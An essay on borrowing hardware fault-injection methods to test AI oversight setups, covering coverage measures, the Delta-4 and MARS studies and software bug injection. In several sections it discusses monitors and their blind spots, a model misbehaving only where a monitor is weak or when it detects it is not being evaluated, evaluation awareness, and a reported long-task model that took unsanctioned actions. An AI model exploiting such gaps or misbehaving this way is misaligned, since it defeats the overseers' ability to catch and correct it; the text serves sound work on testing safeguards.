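# Fault injection for testing AI oversight

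## What fault injection is and what it would test in AI oversight

Fault injection means testing a system by deliberately introducing known faults and observing how the system and its safeguards respond. Engineers have done this since the 1970s, when they began by shorting connections on circuit boards. Later they found that they could use software to create many of the same faults, by flipping bits in memory or altering a program's instructions. Makers of medical, military and automotive electronics now use the method to check that their products react properly when a part goes wrong.

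Fault injection is needed because serious failures are rare. A backup computer that has never had to take over has a clean record whether or not it works, and so does an alarm that has never gone off. Waiting for a real emergency is a slow and expensive way to find out if they work. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes the faults a safeguard is meant to tolerate as its own special inputs. Ordinary use supplies very few of those inputs, so a tester has to supply them.

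Companies that run AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by calling tools such as databases and web services) are in a similar position. They build an oversight setup around each agent, with monitors, permissions, logs, human reviewers and some means of stopping the agent. If the setup raises no alarms, the agent may be behaving well, or the setup may be missing problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that some security incidents during Anthropic's own testing at first went undetected. It also describes a three-week exercise in which one person from METR, an outside evaluation group, probed part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

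### Fault, error, failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though everyday speech uses the words more or less interchangeably. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service to the outside departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state, which may or may not cause a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

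Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment that deliberately makes an agent's tools fail. In one run, the agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half the rows, with no error message. The agent summed those rows and reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. If a company's agent sent such a total to a customer, the truncated read would be the fault, the wrong total in the agent's working context would be the error, and the failure would occur only when the customer received the figure. Comparing the number of rows read with the size of the table before sending the message would prevent the failure, even though the fault and the error would remain.

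Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, and they call that moment activation. If the agent never opens that table, the truncation stays dormant. An undetected error is called latent.

The chain repeats from one component to the next. The half table was a failure of the database and an external fault for the agent. The agent's failure, the wrong total, is in turn a fault for the customer who orders stock based on it. Whether something is a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For AI oversight, the useful boundary encloses the agent and everything meant to catch or contain it, and a failure is harm that gets outside. A fault is any cause that the rest of the system ought to be able to withstand. Misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and compromised models (those altered or taken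 over by an outside party or an accident) are therefore faults inside the system, even if they do their daily work flawlessly.

### Faults, activity, readouts, measures

Arlat and colleagues describe any series of injection experiments by four sets, which they label F, A, R and M.

F is the set of faults to inject. For agents, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies each fault by a target, an activation condition and an operator. In the half-table case, the target would be the link between the agent and its database tool, the condition might be the first query to the sales table, and the operator would be "drop half the rows".

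A is the activity in the system while the fault is present, and it determines whether the fault takes effect. Faults injected into circuit boards can also fail to take effect, but agents make the problem worse because they choose which tools to call. In 118 of the 2,100 runs where Kaynar and colleagues had set up a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. The truncation fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the result had only one row. Arlat and colleagues call an experiment non-significant when the injected fault never becomes an error. In *SSCBench*, a set of fault-injection tests for agents, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) count a run as triggered only when the intervention takes effect and the false information reaches the agent.

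R is the set of readouts the tester records. It includes at least whether the fault took effect, whether anything detected it, and the final result. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* writes each activation into a separate record, which seems wise because the system's own logs may also be under test.

The readouts should also include timing. One of the faults in *SSCBench* blocks a change to a flight booking while the tool still reports success. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then checks the booking, which is unchanged. In another, it sees the unchanged booking first and still makes the same false statement. The final message alone would not distinguish these runs, though the second is surely more worrying. He and colleagues found 44 runs in which an agent relied on the planted falsehood and evidence against it also appeared at some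 point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in only 17 of those runs.

M is the set of measures the tester computes from all this, such as the share of faults detected or the detection latency (the time from a fault's activation to its detection).

### Coverage

The measure that matters most is coverage, the probability that a safeguard handles a fault correctly, given that a fault of the stated kind has been activated:

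coverage = Pr(handled | a fault of the stated kind is active)

A simple estimate of coverage is the number of faults handled divided by the number activated. A monitor's miss rate is one minus its detection coverage.

Coverage depends heavily on the condition after the bar. The truncation changed something in 223 of the 307 truncation runs. Suppose a monitor flagged 180 of those 223 (the 180 is invented). Its coverage is 180 out of 223, or 81%. For the same monitor and the same runs, dividing by all 307 gives 59%, and counting the other 84 runs as successes because the truncation did no damage in them gives 86%.

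Coverage is also different from a failure rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Arlat, in *Dependable Computing and Assessment of Dependability*, sketches the relation like this:

dependability ≈ 1 − Pr(fault) × Pr(error | fault) × Pr(failure | error)

Coverage is roughly one minus the last factor. An injection experiment forces the first factor to one, because the tester puts the fault there, and tries to push the second as high as possible. What it then measures is the third. It yields no information about how often faults turn up on their own, and for a failure rate one needs that too:

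failures per year ≈ activated faults per year × (1 − coverage)

A system with 99% coverage fails about once in ten years if ten faults are activated each year, and about a hundred times a year if ten thousand are. A system with only 50% coverage that meets one fault per decade fails once in twenty years, which is a better record than either. A history without incidents is therefore poor evidence about how good a safeguard is. For hardware, engineers can often estimate how frequently faults occur from records of how components wear out, but it is hard to see where the corresponding number for misaligned models would come from.

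Arlat also concludes from the formula that a safeguard is worth adding only if it greatly reduces the third factor, because it makes the first two worse. Safeguards add components, which can have faults of their own, and self-tests tend to activate faults that would otherwise have stayed dormant. The same reasoning applies directly to a monitor that is itself an AI model.

### What counts as handled

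To define coverage, we first have to define "handled." Arlat observes that this definition depends on the system, and that detection alone is sometimes enough. In an oversight setup, each part has a different job, so each needs its own definition.

| Part of the setup | Handled means | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor: a program, often another AI model, that reads the agent's actions or reasoning | Flagged: it raises an alert about the harmful action | An alert about something harmless in the same session |
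| Permissions and sandbox: limits on what the agent can reach | Blocked or contained: the action fails, or its effects stay inside the permitted area | The agent happened not to try |
| Logs | Recorded: an investigator can work out afterwards which agent did what | A log that lacks the step that mattered |
| Human reviewers | Escalated: the alert reaches someone able to act, who judges it correctly | A reviewer closes the alert without reading it |
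| Means of stopping the agent | Stopped in time: the pause or rollback takes effect before the harm does | A shutdown after the data has left |

The table's division follows what people in the field already think is worth checking. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to examine whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, whether the right people then review the flags, and whether agents can get around their permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than a hundred contributors from companies, governments and universities, lists ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege, auditability, runtime assurance, interruptibility and human oversight are among them, and these five correspond fairly closely to the table's rows.

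The parts also depend on one another. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, reviewers judge 80% of those flags correctly, and the stop arrives in time in 95% of the correctly judged cases. This chain stops about 68% of harmful actions, but a test of the monitor alone would show only the 90% rate. Permissions may block some of the actions the chain misses, so the whole setup can do better than 68%.

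Whether a safeguard handles a fault in time depends on how much time is allowed. Arlat and colleagues treat coverage as a function C(t), the share of activated faults handled within a time t of the fault. The curve rises and then levels off, usually below one, because some faults are never handled. Faults still unhandled when an experiment ends count as misses, even if the safeguard would have caught them an hour later, so the estimate of eventual coverage errs on the low side. Oversight often depends on coverage by a deadline rather than eventual coverage. If an agent can delete a database in two minutes, what matters is C at two minutes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) raises the same problem for agents whose behaviour drifts over a long task, where monitors must detect the drift early enough to trigger containment before small deviations add up. It also warns of alert fatigue and of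 "nominal human-in-the-loop theater", where a person is formally in charge but in practice approves everything. In that case, the reviewers' row of the table would show coverage near zero.

### Finding defects and estimating quality

Testers inject faults for two different reasons, which call for different faults.

Fault removal means looking for defects in the safeguard so that someone can repair them. These defects are mistakes in its design or construction that may show up only when a fault occurs. For this purpose, a tester should choose the cases that seem most likely to slip through, and even one miss is useful. The percentage missed means very little, because the cases were chosen to be difficult. If a monitor misses eight of twenty such cases, it won't necessarily miss 40% of faults in real use.

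Fault forecasting means estimating how well the safeguard will perform in service. For this purpose, Arlat and colleagues recommend running many experiments, with both the faults and the activity statistically sampled from those expected in operation. Choosing difficult cases by hand would bias the estimate.

METR's exercise at Anthropic was a successful case of removal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test that is harder to classify. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built for very long tasks after it took actions it should not have taken, and then added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. To evaluate the new safeguards, staff replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity.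 This is decent evidence that the repair works on the sort of case that prompted it. It is a weak forecast, because the set was small and consisted of misbehaviour that someone had already noticed. Activation is also a problem here, because the model did not necessarily misbehave again in every replay, and a replay in which it behaves well does not test the monitor.

A team can use injected faults both to improve a safeguard and to estimate how reliable it is, but it probably needs different faults for each. Once engineers have repaired a safeguard until it passes a given set of faults, its score on that set no longer predicts how well it will handle others.

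### Faults that might choose their moment

Engineers developed most fault injection methods for hardware, where faults do not adapt to the safeguard. A cracked solder joint does not avoid failing during tests or wait to fail until the error detector is busy. If the tester samples faults and system activity in the proportions that occur in service, the safeguard's average performance in the sample is therefore a fair estimate of its average performance in service.

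A misaligned model might break this link. Imagine a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions on most tasks but only 40% on an unusual kind that makes up 2% of the work. Its coverage on a random sample of tasks would be about 98%. If a model misbehaved only on the unusual tasks, the monitor would catch just 40% of its harmful actions. The 98% figure would be correct but useless for predicting that.

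Dependability theory already covers part of the problem. Avižienis and colleagues include among their examples the logic bomb, malicious code that stays dormant until, say, a set date. But a programmer fixes a logic bomb's trigger in advance, whereas a capable model could in principle judge from its surroundings when to act. Some models can already make a related judgement. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release carried by AAP, warns that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this evaluation awareness among the growing tendencies that safety tests need to withstand.

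Fault injection lets a tester plant harmful behaviour instead of waiting for the model to reveal its own, so the tester can activate a fault that would lie dormant through every ordinary test. However, the tester, not the model, then chooses when the behaviour occurs. To learn how the safeguard would perform against a model that chooses its timing, the tester has to search for the moments when the safeguard is weakest, and the accuracy of the result depends on how good that search is.

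## The Delta-4 network and its hardware faults

Hardware faults are not deliberately timed, which makes an injection study easier to follow from beginning to end. Arlat and colleagues ran one of the most complete studies around 1990 on Delta-4, a European project that built a fault-tolerant computer network. Their study starts with voltages on the pins of chips and ends with an estimate of how much longer the whole network would run before failing.

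Delta-4 was intended for factory automation, office systems and process control, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The network had to work with ordinary computers of different makes, which come with no guarantee of how they will behave when they fail. Its designers therefore ran several copies of each important program on different machines. They also connected each machine to the network through a special controller, which ran a protocol called atomic multicast. Under this protocol, either every working node receives a message or none does, all nodes receive messages in the same order, and all agree on which nodes still belong to the group.

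The controllers also had to be fail-silent. Powell (1991), in *Fail-Silent Hardware for Distributed Systems*, uses the term for a node that either works as specified or stops working. The other machines can continue without a stopped node, but one that keeps sending wrong or contradictory messages can mislead them. According to Powell, surviving K failures takes K+1 copies of a program if machines fail silently and 3K+1 if they do not, so surviving two failures takes three copies or seven. The smaller number is enough only if each controller detects its own faults and cuts itself off.

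### Faults on 86 chips

The test network had four nodes, each consisting of a host computer and its controller. Arlat and colleagues injected faults into only one controller. Their tool, MESSALINE, forced up to three pins at a time to a logical zero or one, along with every wire connected to those pins. It could reach 86 of the controller's chips. Most faults were intermittent, because the team wanted to reproduce the most likely kinds, but others were transient or permanent. During the tests, the nodes exchanged two types of traffic in various patterns, so that faults would occur while the controller was doing different things.

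The team ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, roughly ten weeks of machine time in total. An automated testbed controlled the runs and restarted crashed nodes between them. Arlat and Moraes say in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments* that testers need to check for leftover errors between runs. If an error survives into the next run, its effects could be blamed on the wrong fault.

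The outcome of each run depended on whether the faulty node took itself off the network, which tested the controller's self-checks, and whether the three untouched nodes kept following the multicast rules, which tested the protocol software. The faults hit the same controller that contained the self-checking circuits, so the campaign tested a safeguard while damaging the hardware it ran on.

### From injected fault to outcome

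Arlat and colleagues drew the possible courses of a run as a graph. Every run begins with an injected fault and ends in one of five ways:

- The fault never becomes an error.
- The fault becomes an error, the faulty node detects it and withdraws, and the other nodes carry on correctly. This is what the designers intended.
- The faulty node detects the error, but the other nodes go wrong anyway.
- The faulty node does not detect the error, yet the other nodes carry on correctly.
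- The faulty node does not detect the error, and the other nodes go wrong.

In the team's published example graph, 93% of injected faults became errors. The team excluded the other 7% because a fault that causes no error gives no information about the safeguards. For example, forcing a wire to zero changes nothing if the wire would have carried a zero anyway.

A tester can't identify the runs to set aside from their outcomes alone. Arlat and Moraes point out that when nothing visible happens in a run, the fault may have had no effect, or something may have masked the error. The Delta-4 team fitted a current sensor to each injection device so they could observe activation at the pin. They credited the high activation rate to the intermittent faults and the varied traffic.

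The fourth ending, tolerated but never detected, is the hardest to interpret. Some other, unobserved mechanism may have removed the error, in which case the system did tolerate the fault. Or the error may still have been present when the five-minute run ended. For instance, a fault might corrupt a table that the controller reads only when a new node joins, and no node joined during the run. Arlat and colleagues suggest a pessimistic estimate that treats all such runs as potential failures. They also note that someone drawing the graph in advance might have left out both this path and the one for faults that never become errors.

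The order of events can also change the verdict. Suppose a system delivers a wrong result and then raises an alarm. Arlat and Moraes show that this run counts as a failure if the first event determines the outcome, but as a detection if alarms take priority. The right rule depends on the system. In some aircraft flight-control systems, the controlled process changes slowly enough that an alarm within a set time is still useful. In other systems, the damage is done as soon as the system delivers the wrong result. Testers can apply either rule later if they record the time of every event, rather than only "detected".

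### How long detection takes

The graph also shows the average time faults stayed dormant and the average detection latency. Averaging latency is awkward because some errors are never detected. Suppose, for example, that 100 faults are activated, and a safeguard detects 90 of them after an average of two seconds but misses the other ten for the full five minutes. The average latency is two seconds if only detected faults are included, but about 32 seconds if each miss counts as 300 seconds.

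Arlat and colleagues average latency over only the detected faults, and acknowledge that this is optimistic. Counting each undetected fault as 300 seconds is also flawed, because that is only the length of the experiment, and a fault that the safeguard would never detect has no true latency. The two-second average is fine as long as the 90% coverage appears beside it. Without the coverage figure, a safeguard that missed all the slow cases would look better than one that caught them.

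For hardware, latency turned out to matter much less than coverage. Slow handling is dangerous mainly because a second fault may arrive before the system has dealt with the first. Arlat and colleagues approximate the effect like this:

effective coverage ≈ coverage − (rate of second faults × mean handling time)

If second faults arrive once per thousand hours and handling a fault takes one second, the correction is about three in ten million. The team therefore advised experimenters to focus on estimating eventual coverage. This advice might not apply to AI agents. If an agent attempts a harmful action once an hour and a reviewer needs ten minutes to respond to each attempt, the same formula lowers coverage by about 17 percentage points.

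### Healthy nodes that went down

The team tested several releases of the protocol software and two controller designs, one with limited and one with enhanced self-checking. The table gives the share of activated faults that the network tolerated, followed by the shares in which one, two or all three of the healthy nodes dropped out.

| Controller | Software | Tolerated | One healthy node lost | Two lost | Three lost |
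|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | V2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Limited | V2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
| Enhanced | V2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.12% |

The results in the last three columns were a surprise, because a fail-silent controller should at worst remove its own node from the network. In the first version, about 15% of activated faults also removed at least one healthy node, and about one in 29 took down all four nodes. The team would have missed the worst failures if they had recorded only whether the faulty node withdrew, but they were also monitoring the nodes they had not touched.

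Part of the problem seems to have been the software on the healthy nodes. Between V2 and V2.3, the team used the injection results to debug the protocol but kept the controller design the same, and coverage rose by about five percentage points. Most of the improvement came from reducing the widest failures. Complete losses fell from 3.45% to 0.84%, while losses of a single healthy node hardly changed.

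The larger improvement came mainly from new hardware. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Experimental evaluation of the fault tolerance of an atomic multicast system*, had already concluded from the injections that the controller's self-checks performed poorly, and that this justified an enhanced design with duplicated circuitry. The third row of the table changes the hardware and the software together, so the team also ran some tests of V2.5 on the old controller to separate the two effects. They found no significant change from V2.3.

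Scores measured after repairs can mislead, but probably less so here than usual, because duplicated circuitry catches errors in general and was not added to fix particular troublesome pins. The objection applies more to the software repairs.

Avresky, Arlat and colleagues (1996), in *Fault Injection for Formal Testing of Fault Tolerance*, chose faults by hand to test another Delta-4 protocol, which coordinated the copies of a program. Its designers had already formally verified its specification, meaning that they had checked it mathematically. The researchers mapped the paths the protocol could take and picked faults that would force it down particular paths. In one experiment they gave one of three stations wrong data, which should have made that station abort. In the real program it never did, because there was a mistake in the code that compared the stations' signatures. The designer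 had known that the program sometimes misbehaved but had struggled to find out why, and could now correct the mistake easily.

The same tests exposed a second mistake, a wrong variable in the protocol's design table. The programmers had already corrected it in the code but had not updated the table. Finding two defects in a small number of experiments is a good result, though tests with hand-picked faults can't be used to estimate coverage.

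### From coverage to the life of the network

Arlat and colleagues used a Markov model to estimate how long the network would run before failing, which can't be worked out from the 99.55% coverage alone. A Markov model describes a system as a set of states with a rate for each move between them. Here the states were all four nodes working, one down, two down, and network failure. They put the measured figures into the model and compared the network's mean time to first failure with that of a single node.

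They assumed that host computers cause 90% of node failures and controllers the other 10%. They also assumed that the network always survives a host failure, because the copies of each program vote on the result. What remains is mostly the controller errors that spread. If repairs are quick, the main term of the model is simple:

gain ≈ 1 / (4 × 0.1 × u)

In the formula, 4 is the number of nodes, 0.1 is the controllers' share of failures, and u is the share of controller errors that bring the network down. The formula leaves out the chance that more nodes fail before anyone repairs the first. This chance is normally small because repairs take hours and, as Arlat notes, units typically run for months between failures.

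u depends on how many healthy nodes the network can lose along with the faulty one. The optimistic assumption is that it can survive losing one, so u is 0.12%, the share of cases in which more healthy nodes are lost. The pessimistic assumption is that the network fails if it loses any healthy node, which makes u 0.45%. The formula then gives gains of about 2,000 and 550, close to the 2,000 and 500 that Arlat and colleagues report from the full model.

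These numbers rest on very few events. In 4,019 experiments with an activated fault on the enhanced controller, the network failed to tolerate 18 faults. The percentages in the table imply that the network lost one healthy node in 13 of these cases and all three in the other five. The 95% confidence interval for coverage is only about a third of a percentage point wide, from 99.34% to 99.70%, but the gain depends on the share of faults that get through, which ranges from 0.30% to 0.66%, a factor of more than two. The pessimistic estimate of the gain therefore lies between 400 and 800, and the optimistic one, which depends on just five runs, lies between 800 and 4,000, a tenfold range overall.

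No run took down exactly two healthy nodes, but the team still allowed for the possibility, with an upper limit of 0.07%. This limit contributes to the low end of the optimistic range.

The assumptions matter at least as much as the sampling error. If hosts caused 95% of node failures instead of 90%, the formula would give twice the gain. Arlat and colleagues found that the comparison between versions hardly changes up to 95%, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute figures. The gain is more sensitive to the assumption about voting. If the network failed to survive one host failure in a thousand, the optimistic gain would drop from 2,000 to about 240, because hosts fail much more often than controllers. Even then, the network would be far more dependable than a single machine. The campaign injected no faults into the hosts, so it could not test the voting assumption.

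### The same steps for an AI monitor

A test of an AI monitor could copy this campaign almost step by step.

| Delta-4 | Test of an AI monitor |
|---|---|
| Faults forced on one controller out of four | A planted harmful behaviour in one agent among several, in a copy of the real working environment |
| Two types of traffic in varied patterns | The tasks the agents do at work, in similar proportions |
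| A current sensor at each injection device | A separate record of whether the agent really attempted the harmful action |
| The faulty node leaves the network | The monitor flags the action and the agent's session stops |
| The other nodes keep following the protocol | No harm gets outside, and the other agents can keep working |
| Restart of crashed nodes | New sessions, with files, stored notes and passwords restored |
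| Debugged software and duplicated circuits | A repaired monitor, tested again on cases its developers have not seen |
| A model of the whole network | An estimate of how much the whole oversight setup reduces harm |

The sensor may be the hardest part to reproduce. It is clear when a pin is at the wrong voltage, but testers have to decide when a planted behaviour becomes active. If the monitor reads only actions, they can start timing at the first harmful action. If it also reads the agent's reasoning, a written plan to steal a password may already count, and a good monitor could detect the plan before the agent acts. Testers should define the starting point before the first run, because coverage and latency depend on it.

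Some runs will end with no harm and no alert. An agent might try to send a customer list to an outside address and fail because its login has expired. The oversight setup as a whole tolerated the fault, perhaps by luck, but the monitor missed it. The testers should record both facts and check what the agent left behind. If it saved the address in a notes file that later sessions read, the error is latent, like the ones that may have outlasted the five minutes in Delta-4.

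The loss of healthy nodes in Delta-4 suggests that testers should also watch the agents they have not tampered with. A monitor might respond to one bad agent by pausing every session that uses the same tool, or by sending reviewers so many alerts that they miss a serious one elsewhere. A test that follows only the bad agent would count both cases as successes. The Delta-4 faults struck the controller that carried the self-checks, so a test that copied them faithfully would also damage the oversight setup, for example by cutting off part of the log that the monitor reads.

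The last step, from coverage to the whole system, doesn't require knowing how often nodes fail, because the Delta-4 gain is a comparison with a single node. Likewise, an oversight setup that stops 95% of harmful actions reduces them by a factor of 20, whether the agent attempts one a year or one a day, assuming coverage is the same at both rates. But small uncertainties in coverage grow here too. If coverage is anywhere between 93% and 97%, the factor is between about 14 and 33.

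The calculation still needs a mix of faults that matches real failures. Arlat and Moraes give an example with three modules, each injected with 150 faults. The safeguard detects 67% of the faults in the first module, 73% in the second and 93% in the third, or 78% overall. But the first module causes 80% of the real failures, and weighting the results accordingly lowers the figure to 69%. For AI agents, the modules would be kinds of harmful behaviour, such as leaking data or sabotaging code, and we have no comparable failure records for setting the weights.

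Delta-4's copies protect against failures mainly because separate machines seldom break at the same time. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same weights (the numbers set by training), so they may share the same flaw. A program copied onto three fail-silent machines can survive two hardware failures, but a malicious file that causes an error in one copy of a model may well cause it in the other two.

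## How closely injected faults resemble real ones

The Delta-4 team created faults by forcing voltages onto the pins of chips. In service, faults come from worn-out parts, stray radiation and electrical noise, which may affect a controller quite differently. The 99.55% coverage therefore applies to real use only to the extent that forcing the pins has similar effects. Engineers use the term "representativeness" for how closely injected faults, or their effects, resemble those that occur in real use. *The Art of Fault Injection* (Benso and Di Carlo, 2011) warns that a badly chosen set of faults completely invalidates an experiment, and adds that researchers often choose a kind of fault because their tool can inject it. The usual choice is a single flipped bit, which is easy to inject but only sometimes realistic.

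### Four ways to disturb one computer

Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, measured how much the choice of technique matters. They used four techniques on the same computer, a fault-tolerant real-time system called MARS from the Vienna University of Technology. Its designers wanted each node to be fail-silent, like the Delta-4 controllers, and gave it three layers of error detectors:

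- Hardware detectors in the processor and on the circuit board, which respond to things like illegal instructions, or a message sent outside the node's time slot.
- System software checks, such as whether a variable is within its permitted range.
- End-to-end checks, which put a checksum on each message and run each task twice to compare the results.

The node under test used simulated camera data to run a program that keeps a ball rolling in a circle on a tilting plate. An undisturbed node ran the same program, and a third node compared their messages. If the node under test sent a wrong message without detecting the error, it had violated fail silence.

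Three of the techniques were physical. Researchers in Gothenburg put a processor in a small vacuum chamber with radioactive californium, whose ions flip bits at random places inside the chip. Researchers in Toulouse forced pins with MESSALINE, the tool from the Delta-4 study, and those in Vienna exposed the node to bursts of electromagnetic interference. The fourth technique needed only software. Before loading the program, the researchers flipped one randomly chosen bit in its instructions or data.

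The table shows which detectors responded when the end-to-end checks were on. The percentages leave out runs in which the fault had no visible effect.

| Technique | Detectors that caught most errors | Share caught by end-to-end checks |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy ions | The processor's own | Under 3.6% |
| Forced pins | Special detectors on the circuit board | Under 0.2% |
| Electromagnetic bursts | The processor's own | Under 0.5% |
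| Bit flipped in instructions | The processor's own | Under 25% |
| Bit flipped in data | Message checksums | Over 95% |

The last two rows involve the same fault, one flipped bit, in two different places. A changed instruction tends to make the program execute the wrong steps, so the processor soon attempts an illegal operation. If the flipped bit changes a number instead, the program keeps running normally with the wrong value, and the hardware detects no error.

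The end-to-end checks caught few errors from the physical techniques, but these included errors that every other detector had missed. A tester who only forced pins might still decide that the checks were nearly useless, which would be a serious mistake. Unless the node ran its tasks twice, all four techniques produced some wrong messages that it failed to detect. A tester who flipped bits only in data might decide that the hardware detectors were nearly useless. The software technique never triggered the special detectors on the circuit board, so it gave no information about whether they worked.

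Even with both end-to-end checks on, about 0.5% of the errors that heavy ions caused in the main processor went undetected. This puzzled Arlat and colleagues, because a brief disturbance should not spoil both runs of a task in the same way. They suspected that an ion sometimes left part of the chip stuck, so that both runs gave the same wrong answer. When they added a third run with fixed inputs and a known result, the undetected errors disappeared. They say this supports their explanation but does not prove it, since adding the third run also changed the software. Whatever the cause, the single bit flips that they injected through software did not reproduce the problem.

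### Comparing errors instead of causes

It is hard to say whether forcing a signal onto a chip's pin resembles the faults of a worn-out chip. Arlat and colleagues argue that testers should compare the resulting errors instead. A checksum gives the same result whether radiation or a voltage spike changed the number, so two different faults are equivalent for testing if they cause the same errors. The tester can then use the cheaper technique. If the errors differ, the techniques complement each other, and a thorough test needs both.

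On MARS, the techniques were mostly complementary. Flipping bits in instructions came closest to the physical techniques, and hardware detectors caught over 60% of the resulting errors. Flipping bits in data resembled the physical techniques much less, and hardware detectors caught under 5% of the errors when the end-to-end checks were on.

The argument seems right, but the experiment supports only part of it. Comparing four artificial techniques with one another can't show which most resembles real faults. Arlat and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with real faults would be more convincing, but explain that enough data on them is hard to collect. They also told errors apart mainly by which detector responded, so different errors that trigger the same detector look alike.

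The same reasoning applies to a monitor that reads an AI agent's actions. A planted behaviour is a good test if it leaves the same traces in those actions as real misbehaviour would, even if the training method that produced it is nothing like how a model would go wrong on its own.

### Bugs from the record

Physicists can measure how often radiation flips a bit, but physical laws don't predict programmers' mistakes, so injecting realistic software bugs has to start from records of past ones. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) used bugs from one release of a large IBM operating system. Durães and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, developed G-SWFIT, a practical method of injecting realistic bugs without the program's source code.

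*Field Studies on Resilience*, by Durães, Fonseca and colleagues, describes 668 bugs discovered after release in 12 open-source programs, including the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim. Each bug came with a patch, so the researchers could see what the programmer should have written. Code was missing in 64% of the bugs and wrong in 33%, while fewer than 3% involved code that should not have been there. The researchers also divided the bugs into narrower types, and the 12 most common types accounted for half of the total.

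The broad categories of bugs were distributed much as in the IBM operating system, which suggests that the results hold more widely even though Vim alone supplied 249 of the 668 bugs. Mistakes in algorithms made up 40% of the bugs, compared with 43% at IBM, though missing or faulty checks were more common, at 25% compared with 17%.

Each common type of bug became an injection operator, a rule for creating such bugs automatically. One of the Vim patches added the term `&& !eap->skip` to a condition, so the bug was a missing "and" term, a type that made up about 8% of the collection. The matching operator does the reverse of the patch by finding a condition with an "and" and deleting one of the terms.

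Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, sets out the rules for another operator, "missing function call". Here it is at work on an invented program that adds up a sales table and sends the total to a customer:

```
total = add_up(rows);
check_row_count(rows);
if (total > limit) {
    alert(total);
}
send(total);
```

The operator deletes one function call at a time and makes a separate faulty program for each deletion. It skips calls whose result the program uses, such as `add_up`, and calls that are the only statement in their block, such as `alert`. That leaves two faulty programs, one without `check_row_count` and one without `send`. G-SWFIT removes the call instruction from the machine code, so testers can use it on commercial software whose source code they don't have.

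Flipping bits in a running program is a poor substitute for such operators. Natella describes an earlier experiment in which bit flipping could not reproduce bugs in algorithms or in larger pieces of functionality, which together made up 46% of the 668 bugs.

### Bugs that testing would have caught

Both faulty versions of the sales program contain a common type of bug, but the version without `check_row_count` is more realistic because only its bug has much chance of surviving until release. That version works correctly until the database returns an incomplete table. In the version without `send`, no customer ever receives a total, so the first test anyone ran would reveal the bug.

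Natella measured how often this problem arises. He used the G-SWFIT operators to inject more than 76,000 bugs, one at a time, into the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL and into RTEMS, an operating system for embedded devices. He then ran 50 of the developers' tests on each faulty version. If more than half the tests caught a bug, he counted it as unrepresentative, because the developers would have found and fixed it before release.

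By this standard, 15% of the injected bugs in MySQL were unrepresentative, 23% in PostgreSQL and 72% in RTEMS. The cut-off at half the tests is arbitrary, but moving it would change these figures little, because most bugs were caught either by fewer than a fifth of the tests or by more than nine-tenths. The figure for RTEMS is probably high because its tests are thorough, and better tests leave fewer injected bugs that resemble the real ones that escape testing. The full set of RTEMS tests runs 96% of the system's code, compared with 76% for MySQL and 66% for PostgreSQL.

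The location of an injected bug affected whether it was representative, but its type made no significant difference. Natella therefore trained classification programs to choose suitable locations from measures such as a function's length and its connections to other functions. Selecting locations this way removed up to 69% of the injected bugs. The design of *G-SWFIT* had focused much more on which bugs to inject than on where to put them. A tester who plants behaviours in AI agents could easily do the same by trying many kinds of misbehaviour in one simple task.

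However, the bugs that remain after the easy ones are removed rarely cause failures. Natella took more than 9,000 of the MySQL bugs that at most three tests had caught, and ran each faulty version for 30 minutes under a demanding workload. Only 2.4% caused a failure. This confirms that the bugs were hard to find, but also means that a tester would need about 40 of them to see one failure. Some may have had no effect on the program at all. No test could catch such bugs, so they would still count as representative. Passing the developers' tests is also only part of what makes a bug realistic, and Natella did not compare the remaining bugs with real ones from the same three systems.

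People who write bugs by hand may instead make them too hard to detect. Andrews et al. (2005) found that hand-written bugs seemed harder to detect than real ones, whereas automatically generated bugs were similar to real ones. This evidence is fairly thin, since only one of the programs they studied, with about 6,000 lines of code, contained real bugs.

### Real bugs with no artificial counterpart

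*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) made a much larger comparison. Mutants are bugs that a tool creates by making small changes throughout a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a statement. Developers mostly use them to check their tests, since a good set of tests should catch most mutants.

The team collected 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they took the developers' tests and added one that exposed the bug. They then checked whether the new test also caught any mutant the old tests had missed. If it did, at least one mutant resembled the real bug in that the same test was needed to catch both.

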